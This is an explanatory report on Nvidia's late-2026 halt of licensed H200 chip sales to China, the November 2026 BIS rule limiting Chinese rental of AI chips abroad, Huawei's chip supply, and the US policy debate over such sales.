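In its written outlook, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. This forecast is much weaker evidence than the statement about shipments, because Nvidia had been leaving China out of its forecasts for more than a year. Huang told CNN in June 2025 that it would do so, Fortune (2025) reported. That October he said, "In all of our forecasts, we assume zero for China," and called any sales there a bonus, according to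 Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*.

The forecast for the October 2026 quarter had also assumed zero sales, but Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of the chips. If Kress had mentioned only the forecast, investors would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

### The week of the halt

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on Thursday, November 12, the day after its board met to consider removing him, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). He also left the board. Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. Harvey Jones, a director who had once run Synopsys, a chip-design software company, became Nvidia's first board chair.

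Jones told investors that the resignation followed a disclosure of personal behavior that did not fit the company's code of conduct, as Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported. That explanation has nothing to do with selling chips to China. But news reports in the preceding days had alleged that Huang had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for Beijing. China called the spying claims "purely unsubstantiated" and accused Washington of using them as a pretext for "technology blockades", according to Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*

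The allegations damaged Nvidia's position in Washington whether or not they were true. Huang had been the main advocate of the H200 sales, and CBS News reported that the allegations had increased scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China.

On Monday, November 16, BIS issued a new rule, mainly about chips that Chinese companies rent. The same day, The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggested that Washington might tighten its policy after Huang's exit, since lawmakers were debating the annual defense bill.

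On Tuesday morning, several hours before the earnings call, Nvidia announced that its board had set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The standing committee oversees the company's national security policies, export control compliance and trade risks. It will meet at least once a quarter and oversee work to strengthen Nvidia's security and compliance teams, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Gives Its Board a New Role in Security and Export Control* (2026). The existing trade compliance team will report to the committee, according to Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026). Staff with doubts about a buyer could then take them directly to the directors, who are not responsible for sales targets.

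CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* linked the committee to growing concern that Nvidia had let restricted products reach China.

Huang also said publicly on Tuesday that he was willing to return. Hours later, on the call, Jones said the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Within a week the board reinstated him, 11 days after his resignation. Kress therefore made her statement during the very short period when Huang was not running Nvidia, and he could reverse the halt if the board let him.

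### What Nvidia gave up

The halt cost Nvidia very little. In the October quarter, the company took in $2.4 billion in less than two days, on average. The table compares that amount with other figures from Nvidia's results and outlook.

| | Amount | $2.4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, October quarter | $115.8 billion | 2.1% |
| Growth in revenue since the July quarter | $19.6 billion | 12% |
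| Forecast revenue, January quarter | $130 billion | 1.8% |
| Margin of error in that forecast | $3.9 billion either way | 62% |

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put Nvidia's revenue forecast at about $130 billion. Nvidia gave a margin of 3% either way, and another quarter of H200 sales as good as the last would have fit within that margin. The forecast also covers an extra week, so revenue per week would grow by about 4%, compared with 12% for the whole quarter.

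The effect on profit is also small. If the H200 had Nvidia's usual gross margin before the tariff, the company kept between $1.2 billion and $1.65 billion of the $2.4 billion, depending on the customs value it declared. That is roughly 1.5% to 2% of the $77.5 billion in operating income Nvidia reported for the quarter.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter, but the halt is not a plausible cause. Because Nvidia paid the 25% tariff itself, it probably earned a lower margin on the H200 in China than on its other products. Halting those sales should raise the average margin very slightly.

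Nvidia also gave up the chance of larger sales later. BIS had licensed about 580,000 H200s by May, and Nvidia had probably sold no more than about 110,000. At $30,000 each, the remaining 470,000 would have brought in about $14 billion, or 11 days of revenue at the October rate, but only if Beijing had let them in.

The halt was less important to investors than Nvidia's growth forecast for the next fiscal year, which the company raised on the call from 70% to roughly 75%, according to Kerravala.

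### Beijing's import limits

Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s is the best documented of the possible reasons for the halt, though nobody at Nvidia has cited it. The refusal also gave Nvidia a commercial motive, because the company could not recover the tariff on chips that Beijing then kept out.

Beijing's import restrictions explain why Nvidia's H200 sales were small. But the restrictions had been in place all year, and sales still grew in the October quarter, so something would have had to change in the autumn for sales to stop.

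Nvidia may have halted sales because it had nearly used up the imports Beijing was willing to approve. Reuters had reported that total approvals might stay under 200,000 chips, and sales of up to 110,000 could have used more than half of that. Nvidia might then have filled its existing orders and seen no sign of more. This explanation is a guess based on those figures, and it would fit a pause better than a permanent exit.

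A lack of interest among Chinese companies is a less likely explanation. Reuters reviewed Chinese computing projects and found more than $3 billion worth that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The projects ranged from wealthy coastal cities to remote western provinces. Some may use Nvidia chips other than the H200, but they show customers still wanted Nvidia's products in the week Huang resigned.

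Kress's silence is also weak evidence that Beijing was not solely responsible for the halt. On the call a year earlier, she had readily blamed geopolitics and competition for the lack of large Chinese orders, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She could have given a similar answer in 2026, which would have placed responsibility outside Nvidia. However, the board was still investigating the circumstances of Huang's departure, and its lawyers may have wanted her to say as little as possible about China.

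### A board that wanted less political risk

Nvidia's new leaders may have decided that the H200 sales were no longer worth the trouble they caused in Washington. Jones said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board announced its export control committee on the same day as the halt.

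The decision was also a sharp change from Huang's policy. In April, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Nvidia had always tried to expand its business in China and had now clearly changed its position, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Now Finance.

This explanation is credible because H200 sales to China brought in about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, while the US government could affect much of the rest through export licenses for other countries and new laws. A cautious director could reasonably give up the 2% to reduce the chance of a wider crackdown, particularly when the chief executive had just left amid allegations about a suspected Chinese spy.

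Still, only the timing supports this connection. Jones spoke about national security in general, and neither he nor Kress is known to have linked the halt to Huang's departure or to the new committee. The committee probably did not make the decision, since Nvidia announced the committee only hours before the call. Kress had also been chief financial officer throughout the time Nvidia lobbied for the sales and applied for the licenses, so she was not a newcomer with a different view of China.

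Huang's return is a chance to test the explanation for the halt. If Beijing's limits caused it, a different chief executive should make no difference until Beijing changes its policy. If the board's caution caused it, Huang has a motive to resume shipments, and the directors would have to let him or stop him.

Both causes most likely contributed. Beijing had kept the business so small that Nvidia could drop it at almost no cost, and the events of that week made it politically harder to continue. Neither fully explains the halt. If Beijing had let in all the licensed chips, the board would have been giving up a business worth many billions of dollars, and would probably have thought much harder about it.

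### The new rule, factory capacity and the licenses

The new BIS rule came out the day before the call, which makes it an obvious possible cause of the halt. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) listed the rule among the uncertainties facing Nvidia, along with the change of chief executive and pressure on profit margins, but did not say that it caused the halt.

The rule is an unlikely cause because it mainly concerns chips that Chinese companies rent, whereas the H200s Kress was talking about were going to mainland China under licenses Nvidia already had. If anything, the rule should have made those chips more attractive, because a Chinese company that loses access to rented chips abroad has to find computing power at home.

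The rule could still have added to the board's political worries as a sign that Washington was becoming stricter, and Nvidia may have known about it before Monday. But it would not have made the H200 sales any harder in practice.

Factory capacity is a weaker explanation, although Nvidia was busy with newer products. Kerravala reported that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia also had a reason to prefer other buyers, because the tariff cut its profit on every H200 it sold to China.

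That is a reason to stop making H200s for China, but not to stop shipping finished ones, because holding back finished chips frees no capacity. A chip takes months to make, so switching the factories to other products would reduce shipments only gradually. Nvidia also cannot simply turn an H200 order into a Rubin order, because TSMC makes Rubin processors on a newer production process, though the two chips may compete for packaging and other supplies.

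Kress would also have had little reason to hide this explanation, because investors would have been pleased to hear that Nvidia had better uses for its factories.

As supplies tightened, Nvidia may also have found it harder to certify to BIS that its sales to China did not delay American orders. There is no direct evidence of this, and the problem would affect new production much more than chips in stock.

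The H200 licenses had almost certainly not run out. BIS granted them in 2026, and its licenses normally last four years. BIS can set a shorter period, but it would have had to be unusually short for the licenses to expire by November. Nvidia had also not come close to the maximum quantities they allowed.

A license can also become unusable if the exporter cannot meet one of its conditions. BIS might have disqualified the testing laboratory, for example, but that would have stopped sales only until Nvidia found another. Nvidia might also have learned something about a buyer that made its earlier assurances false, but a problem with one buyer would not explain a halt to all of them.

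Finally, someone in the administration could have asked Nvidia to stop without formally withdrawing the licenses. This is hard to rule out, because Huang had often dealt with Trump privately and by phone. But when the government imposed the H20 license requirement in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed it in a filing. In November 2026, Betz and other reporters described Nvidia as stopping despite US approval, and Kress still called the products "licensed".

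### Whether the halt ended the arrangement

Reuters said only that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement. That fits the facts better than Technopolis News's claim that Nvidia had ended a "tariff loophole" or TechCrunch's claim that the company was abandoning China.

The halt covered only part of Nvidia's business with China. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about $11 billion of its revenue in the October quarter, and the licensed Hopper chips made up less than a quarter of that. Kress did not say that Nvidia would stop selling the other products, some of which may have gone to sites in other countries.

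Nvidia also could not end the arrangement by itself, because BIS grants the licenses and Trump imposed the tariff. An unused license stays valid until it expires or BIS suspends or revokes it, and nothing Kress said suggests that BIS had done either.

The Commerce Department's later comments also fit this reading. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records two days after the call, a BIS spokesperson defended the review process. If BIS had already withdrawn the licenses, the spokesperson would probably have said so, since that would have answered much of the criticism. This is good evidence that BIS had not revoked them all, but it does not confirm that every license is still valid.

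The difference affects how quickly sales could resume. Nvidia said its applications had taken more than half a year, so if BIS had revoked the licenses, it would have to apply again and wait. If the licenses were still valid, Nvidia could ship chips as soon as it had them tested and paid the duty, although the buyers would still need Beijing's approval.

Kress's statement did not apply to AMD, which also has licenses, for 300,000 MI325X chips. AMD can use them regardless of what Nvidia does, though its sales are subject to the same tariff and also need import approval. Its chips could become more attractive to Chinese companies that had been waiting for H200s, if those companies are willing to adapt their software.

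The halt could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. The H200 is an aging chip, and if Nvidia stops ordering it from TSMC, the company could ship only its remaining stock. Restarting production would take months and require space in busy factories. By then, Chinese companies might have better domestic chips, or Washington might have changed the rules again.

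## The November 2026 rule on rented chips, and what Chinese companies can still use

The day before Nvidia announced its halt, the US government also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. An interim final rule from BIS, in effect since November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Interim final rules are binding immediately, but BIS can still revise this one after the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

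The rule probably matters more to Chinese AI developers than the halt does. They could rent Blackwell chips abroad, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell them, and they didn't have to wait for Beijing to approve an import.

### Why renting was legal

A company in Shanghai that rents a chip in Malaysia receives the results of the chip's calculations but never the chip itself. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power this way was outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy a thousand B200s and rent them all to a Chinese lab, even though BIS would not have let the lab buy one.

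Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the same chips through a foreign subsidiary. BIS had required a license for such sales since November 2023, but for a year exporters had some reason to doubt that the requirement still applied. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and restated parts of the older controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left unclear which of the restated controls still applied.

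BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026, with guidance that the 2023 license requirement remained in force wherever the subsidiary was, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so adding a holding company in Singapore does not avoid it. BIS presented the guidance as a clarification, so an exporter that had supplied such subsidiaries without a license in the previous year could not safely assume it had acted legally.

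That left renting as the main lawful way to use newer chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called it "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips.

### The Treasury's part in the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" here means AI, a term that an executive order replaced.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

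The Treasury's role may reflect a quarrel with the Commerce Department. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reported that Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

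### Who needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chip, though some summaries incorrectly describe remote access itself as the export. A company needs a license to export an advanced AI chip, or to move it between or within foreign countries, if it knows the chip is going to a data center that will give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The data center can be in any foreign country. The same rule applies to customers from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

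In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Chip exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A startup in Singapore with a parent company in Beijing, for example, counts as Chinese. Data centers that serve companies from the embargoed countries must also identify the end users.

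The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data center bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese lab, the owner or operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

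BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. ByteDance, for example, could presumably still rent chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok. The exemption could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can also train a language model, and the data center's operator would have to know what its customer was using them for.

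Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these older arrangements contestable. A data center that bought its chips lawfully and keeps the same customer has not clearly exported or transferred anything since the rule took effect, so it is unclear what violation it would be committing. But BIS may not need to prove a violation to get data centers to comply, because most will want to buy more chips later.

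### A Malaysian data center at the threshold

The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. As in the H200 licensing rule, combined TPP is the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. The table gives the largest number of chips within the limit.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips without a rental license | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 11,984,824 |
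| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 11,988,000 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 11,900,000 |

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center near Kuala Lumpur with 200 servers, each containing eight B200s. A Chinese AI lab asks to rent 41 of the servers. Those servers hold 328 chips with a combined TPP of 11,808,000, so the operator does not need a license. If the lab asks for one more server, the total rises to 336 chips with a combined TPP of 12,096,000, and the operator needs a license. The other servers don't count as long as Chinese companies have no access to them.

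It is less clear whether the limit applies to the combined total if two unrelated Chinese labs rent 21 servers each. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power supplied to Chinese "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". A cautious operator would add the two together. It would also have to count servers at its other sites if the sites share work and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and named the threshold as a subject for comments to BIS.

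The limit applies to speed, not hours, so the lab could use its 41 servers day and night all year. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for training, 328 B200s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would finish a training run of about 8 × 10²³ operations in about 33 days. Without a license, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run experiments or to train a model that was respectable by the standards of 2023. It cannot rent anything close to the tens of thousands of chips used to train the biggest models.

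The rule restricts training far more than inference, which fits BIS's stated concern about Chinese companies training advanced models. A company can keep inference under the limit by serving users in Indonesia from one small data center and users in Brazil from another, because the two do not need to work together. Training a large model across many small, separate sites is much harder.

### The five countries with their own license requirement

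Malaysia is also one of five countries where sending any advanced AI chip now requires a license, whoever rents it. The others are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The operator near Kuala Lumpur would therefore need a license to buy another 100 servers, even if every customer was Malaysian. An American company building next door would not need one, as long as BIS received the required reports about the chips. Either company would need a license to rent 42 servers to the Chinese lab.

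This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in some of their fastest-growing foreign markets, since local competitors have to wait for BIS. It may also make the rule easier to enforce, because BIS has far more power over American companies than over foreign ones.

BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The threat seems aimed at governments that want the investment data centers bring and have little reason of their own to ask who uses them.

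The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the older license requirements for several groups of countries at the same time, so it added Malaysia and the other four to an existing list.

### How the rental rule differs from the H200 arrangement

| | H200 sales to mainland China | Chips rented to Chinese companies abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies to BIS | Nvidia | The chip exporter or the data center |
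| Chips open to case-by-case review | Those below the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, such as the H200 | Also newer chips, such as the B200 |
| Amount allowed without a license | None | A combined TPP of 12 million per data center or linked group |
| Payment to the US government | 25% import tariff | No such tariff |
| Permission from Beijing | Import approval | No import approval, since the chips stay abroad |

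The second row is the strangest, because BIS presumes it will refuse to let a Chinese company buy a single B200 but has promised to judge an application to rent the company 1,000 of them on its merits. One possible reason is that a data center can cut off a customer who breaks the conditions, while BIS can't recover a chip that is already in China. Still, the customer keeps any models it has already trained. BIS had not had time to show how it would use this discretion, and case-by-case review could turn out to be nearly as strict as a presumption of denial.

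The Treasury gains nothing when rentals are approved, because chips for Malaysia can go straight there from Taiwan without incurring the 25% tariff. If the administration had mainly wanted money from Chinese demand for AI chips, it would have had reason to favor H200 sales over rentals. The rule does favor sales, but BIS justified it on security grounds, and there is no evidence that revenue influenced the decision.

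The two policies also treat Chinese customers differently. The January H200 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers to block only prohibited remote users, such as military ones, so an ordinary company in Shanghai can rent an H200 from Alibaba in China. If the same company rents chips in Malaysia, it counts toward the limit even if its business is harmless.

Inspectors can visit a data center in Southeast Asia. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents inspected Megaspeed's sites together with Singapore's police, according to ABC News. To enforce the rental limit, inspectors would also need the data center's customer records and a way to find out who owns the customers.

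### Suppliers cut off more than the rule required

Nvidia had begun to limit rentals to Chinese companies before the rule came out. Downing (2026) reported on November 9, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia required its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their use non-Chinese. Under that quota, the operator near Kuala Lumpur could have rented up to 784 of its 1,600 B200s to Chinese companies. Under the BIS rule, it can rent them only 333 without a license. The gap grows with the size of the data center, because Nvidia's quota is a percentage and the BIS limit is fixed. Nvidia's quota is stricter only in data centers with fewer than about 680 B200s.

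Some sellers of Nvidia chips then went further than either, telling smaller cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This makes the practical limit zero for those cloud companies. The sellers' caution is understandable, since a seller can't easily monitor how many servers a customer rents out or to whom, and it could be liable if it should have known that the total would pass 12 million.

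The effects were largest in Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in the region that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. Under certain conditions, BIS allows shipments already in transit on November 19 to arrive by December 21.

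Data centers that had counted on Chinese tenants now had spare chips. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that rental prices for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell and that operators in Asia looked for American customers instead. In mainland China, however, Blackwell servers had become much more expensive that autumn. The rule widens the price gap between the two markets because Chinese companies can no longer bid freely for the chips abroad.

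### Was the rule a bigger loss than the halt?

Nvidia sold at most about 110,000 H200s to China before it stopped shipping them, and large Chinese companies had perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 of those on the mainland. No equally good count exists for the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The closest figure is SemiAnalysis's $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

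The number of chips that represents depends on the price and length of the contracts. The table uses an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per Blackwell chip, around the clock, or about $35,000 a year. Its H200 equivalents are based on TPP and count each Blackwell chip as a B200, which is worth about 2.3 H200s.

| Average contract | Blackwell chips | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 359,000 | 816,000 |
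| Three years | 120,000 | 272,000 |
| Five years | 72,000 | 163,000 |

Even assuming five-year contracts, the lost rentals represent more computing power than all the H200s Nvidia sold to China. The two would be about equal if the rentals also cost $6 an hour. Some of the canceled business may have been for non-Chinese customers, since suppliers became wary of the whole region, and some of the delayed business may resume once data centers get licenses. But the figure leaves out existing rentals that will have to end or shrink by February.

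Beijing had already blocked most deliveries of the H200s that BIS licensed, so Nvidia's halt took away few chips that Chinese companies were actually getting. If Beijing had let in every licensed H200, the halt would have deprived them of about another 470,000 chips, more than the rentals in two of the three rows. Chinese companies were, however, getting access to chips by renting them until the US government restricted the practice.

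The rule and the halt also make each other worse for Chinese labs. The labs may now train their models at home and run them abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reported, again citing SemiAnalysis. That would suit the threshold, but training at home requires large numbers of good chips in China, and that same week Nvidia stopped shipping the best chip it could legally sell there.

### Nvidia chips that remain available

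Chinese companies can keep using the H200s they have already received, because the halt applies only to new shipments. A company with 10,000 of them on the mainland has a combined TPP of 158 million, about 13 times what one foreign data center can now rent to Chinese customers without a license. That is enough for serious training, but the chips will wear out and fall further behind Rubin over time.

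Planned projects are in a worse position than finished ones. Reuters found $3.2 billion of projects that depend on restricted Nvidia chips. At October's mainland price of roughly $840,000 for a server with eight H200s, that money would buy at most about 30,000 chips, and fewer after the cost of buildings and power. This is small compared with the estimates for rentals, but a developer who has designed a data center around Nvidia's chips can't simply fill it with Huawei's, which need different software and often more electricity for the same work.

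Chinese companies can also buy Nvidia cards that are weak enough to stay within the US limits, such as the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for workstations. Downing reported that these cards were running short too, even before the new rule. Workstation cards can run smaller models quite well, but they are a poor substitute for data-center chips when training large ones, since they generally lack the fast memory and connections.

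Smuggling is another source of chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be about 750,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each.

The rule also leaves a large legal gap. Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The new BIS license requirement applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. The rule therefore closes only the foreign part of the remote-access loophole, and only above the threshold, although *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described it as closing the loophole. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access more generally. Until it becomes law, the main obstacles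 for a Chinese company in the United States are political, and few American suppliers may want to be its partner.

### Huawei's chips

Chinese chips are the only supply that Washington cannot cut off directly, but there are not nearly enough of them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. It estimated that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

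China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power. China can make up for the inefficiency by building more power plants, but not for a shortage of chips. Comparing two sites can't measure the gap between the two countries, because China may spread its chips over more places.

Huawei's chips are already useful for inference. In December 2026 the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also released the code, which should save other companies some of the work of moving their models off Nvidia's chips. This is good evidence that the Ascend 950 can run a modern model for paying users, but little evidence about whether it can train one.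 Beijing still let companies have H200s for training.

The November rule makes it harder for some Chinese chip designers to have their chips made in foreign factories. BIS presumes that an advanced processor from a factory such as TSMC's is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. Designers based in certain countries, or with parent companies there, now have fewer ways to prove that theirs is not. The change leaves Chinese-owned firms that design chips in third countries more dependent on China's own factories, which are already short of capacity.

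Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign access to Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule alone would not cut Moonshot off entirely, because data centers can apply for licenses or stay below the threshold. Whether the lab slows down that much depends on how many licenses BIS grants by February and whether suppliers go back to serving Chinese customers.

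## The dispute in Washington over selling the H200

Supporters of the H200 sales said the chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology and take business away from Huawei. Opponents said the chips would relieve China's shortage of computing power and help its military. Most people on both sides assumed that Beijing would let the chips in. It let in very few, so 2026 was a poor test of either prediction.

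Congress worked on bills to limit such sales throughout the year. By early December, its leaders had agreed to put three of them into the annual defense bill, but none of the three bans the H200.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued for selling, partly because of software. Developers write AI programs for a particular family of chips, so a company that has used Nvidia's for years has code, tools and engineers that it can't easily move to Huawei's. If it can keep buying Nvidia chips, it has little reason to switch. The administration argued that sales would keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to the New York Times opinion essay *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*.

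Huang put the idea more politely in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which he gave to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He said the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." He did not mention the H200.

Supporters of the sales also argue that Nvidia can spend what it earns in China on designing better chips. They say Huawei, with fewer sales, has less to spend on its own chips and fewer customers to find faults in them.

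ITIF added that refusing to sell had served Beijing's interests. It also rejected the claim by some Democratic senators that H200 sales would "squander America's primary advantage in the AI race", arguing that Nvidia already had better chips.

### Did the sales slow Huawei?

H200 sales hurt Huawei only if Chinese companies buy the H200 instead of Huawei's chips. If they buy both, Huawei loses little and China gets more computing power. The arguments for and against selling therefore depend on whether the H200 replaces Chinese chips or adds to them.

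Most of the evidence suggests that selling H200s to China adds to its supply of AI chips rather than displacing Huawei's. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argued that China could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, so Huawei would sell everything it made anyway. Beijing could also guarantee Huawei customers by regulating what state buyers purchase.

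SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make enough processors for "a large domestic demand" by giving Huawei less than half of its advanced capacity. But AI chips also need fast memory, which China was short of. SemiAnalysis expected this to limit China to about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Mainland prices for H200 servers had tripled by October 2026, which also suggests that Chinese companies were buying whatever they could get.

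Beijing's rationing further protected Huawei by keeping most inference work for Chinese chips and holding Nvidia's sales to at most about 110,000 H200s. There is no sign that these sales slowed Chinese chipmaking, and it would be surprising if they had.

Much larger H200 sales might have left Huawei with less money for research, because competition could have forced it to lower its prices even if it sold every chip it made. But Beijing could prevent this, and it did. ITIF was probably right that Beijing welcomed limits on Nvidia's sales, but Beijing imposed its own limits when Washington removed the American ones, which weakens ITIF's argument.

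### Did they keep China on American technology?

Chinese labs kept using Nvidia chips for training in 2026, but few of those chips were H200s sold under the arrangement. The labs had older chips, rented newer ones abroad and sometimes used smuggled ones.

Chinese commentators disagreed about whether to buy the H200. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from ETO, a project that tracks emerging technology, described a "buy" camp that wanted the best available chips so that Chinese AI would not fall further behind. That camp saw Nvidia chips as a way to catch up and did not necessarily want to depend on them. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this point in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, arguing that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and intends to replace it.

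Washington's reversals over the H20 and Nvidia's later halt also gave Chinese companies a reason to want a second supplier, even if they preferred Nvidia's chips.

The weakest argument for the sales is that they help pay for Nvidia's research. Nvidia's gross profit on H200 sales to China equaled at most about 2% of its operating income in the October quarter, so it could have paid for the same research without them. Selling all 580,000 licensed H200s at $30,000 each would have brought in only $17.4 billion, about 15% of one quarter's revenue. The 25% tariff also weakened this argument, because it could take up to a third of Nvidia's gross profit on each chip.

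### The case against selling

Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the same CFR collection that China matches or surpasses the United States in the data, researchers, algorithms and electricity that AI needs, and trails only in chips. He concluded that export controls on chips are the only American policy that can slow China's progress in AI.

Premier Li Qiang and Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, have also called the lack of advanced chips a major constraint. Both had a reason to complain because they wanted the controls lifted, but the actions of Chinese companies support their claim. The New York Times reported that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a new model on Chinese chips in the summer of 2025. When DeepSeek later released a model that trailed American ones, it blamed limited computing power.

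The Institute for Progress calculated that the H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. It also noted that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

Companies short of chips can also fall further behind. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that companies with more chips can build better AI products, earn more from them and spend the money on research. Selling chips to Chinese AI companies could therefore strengthen those companies for years, even if the chips soon become outdated.

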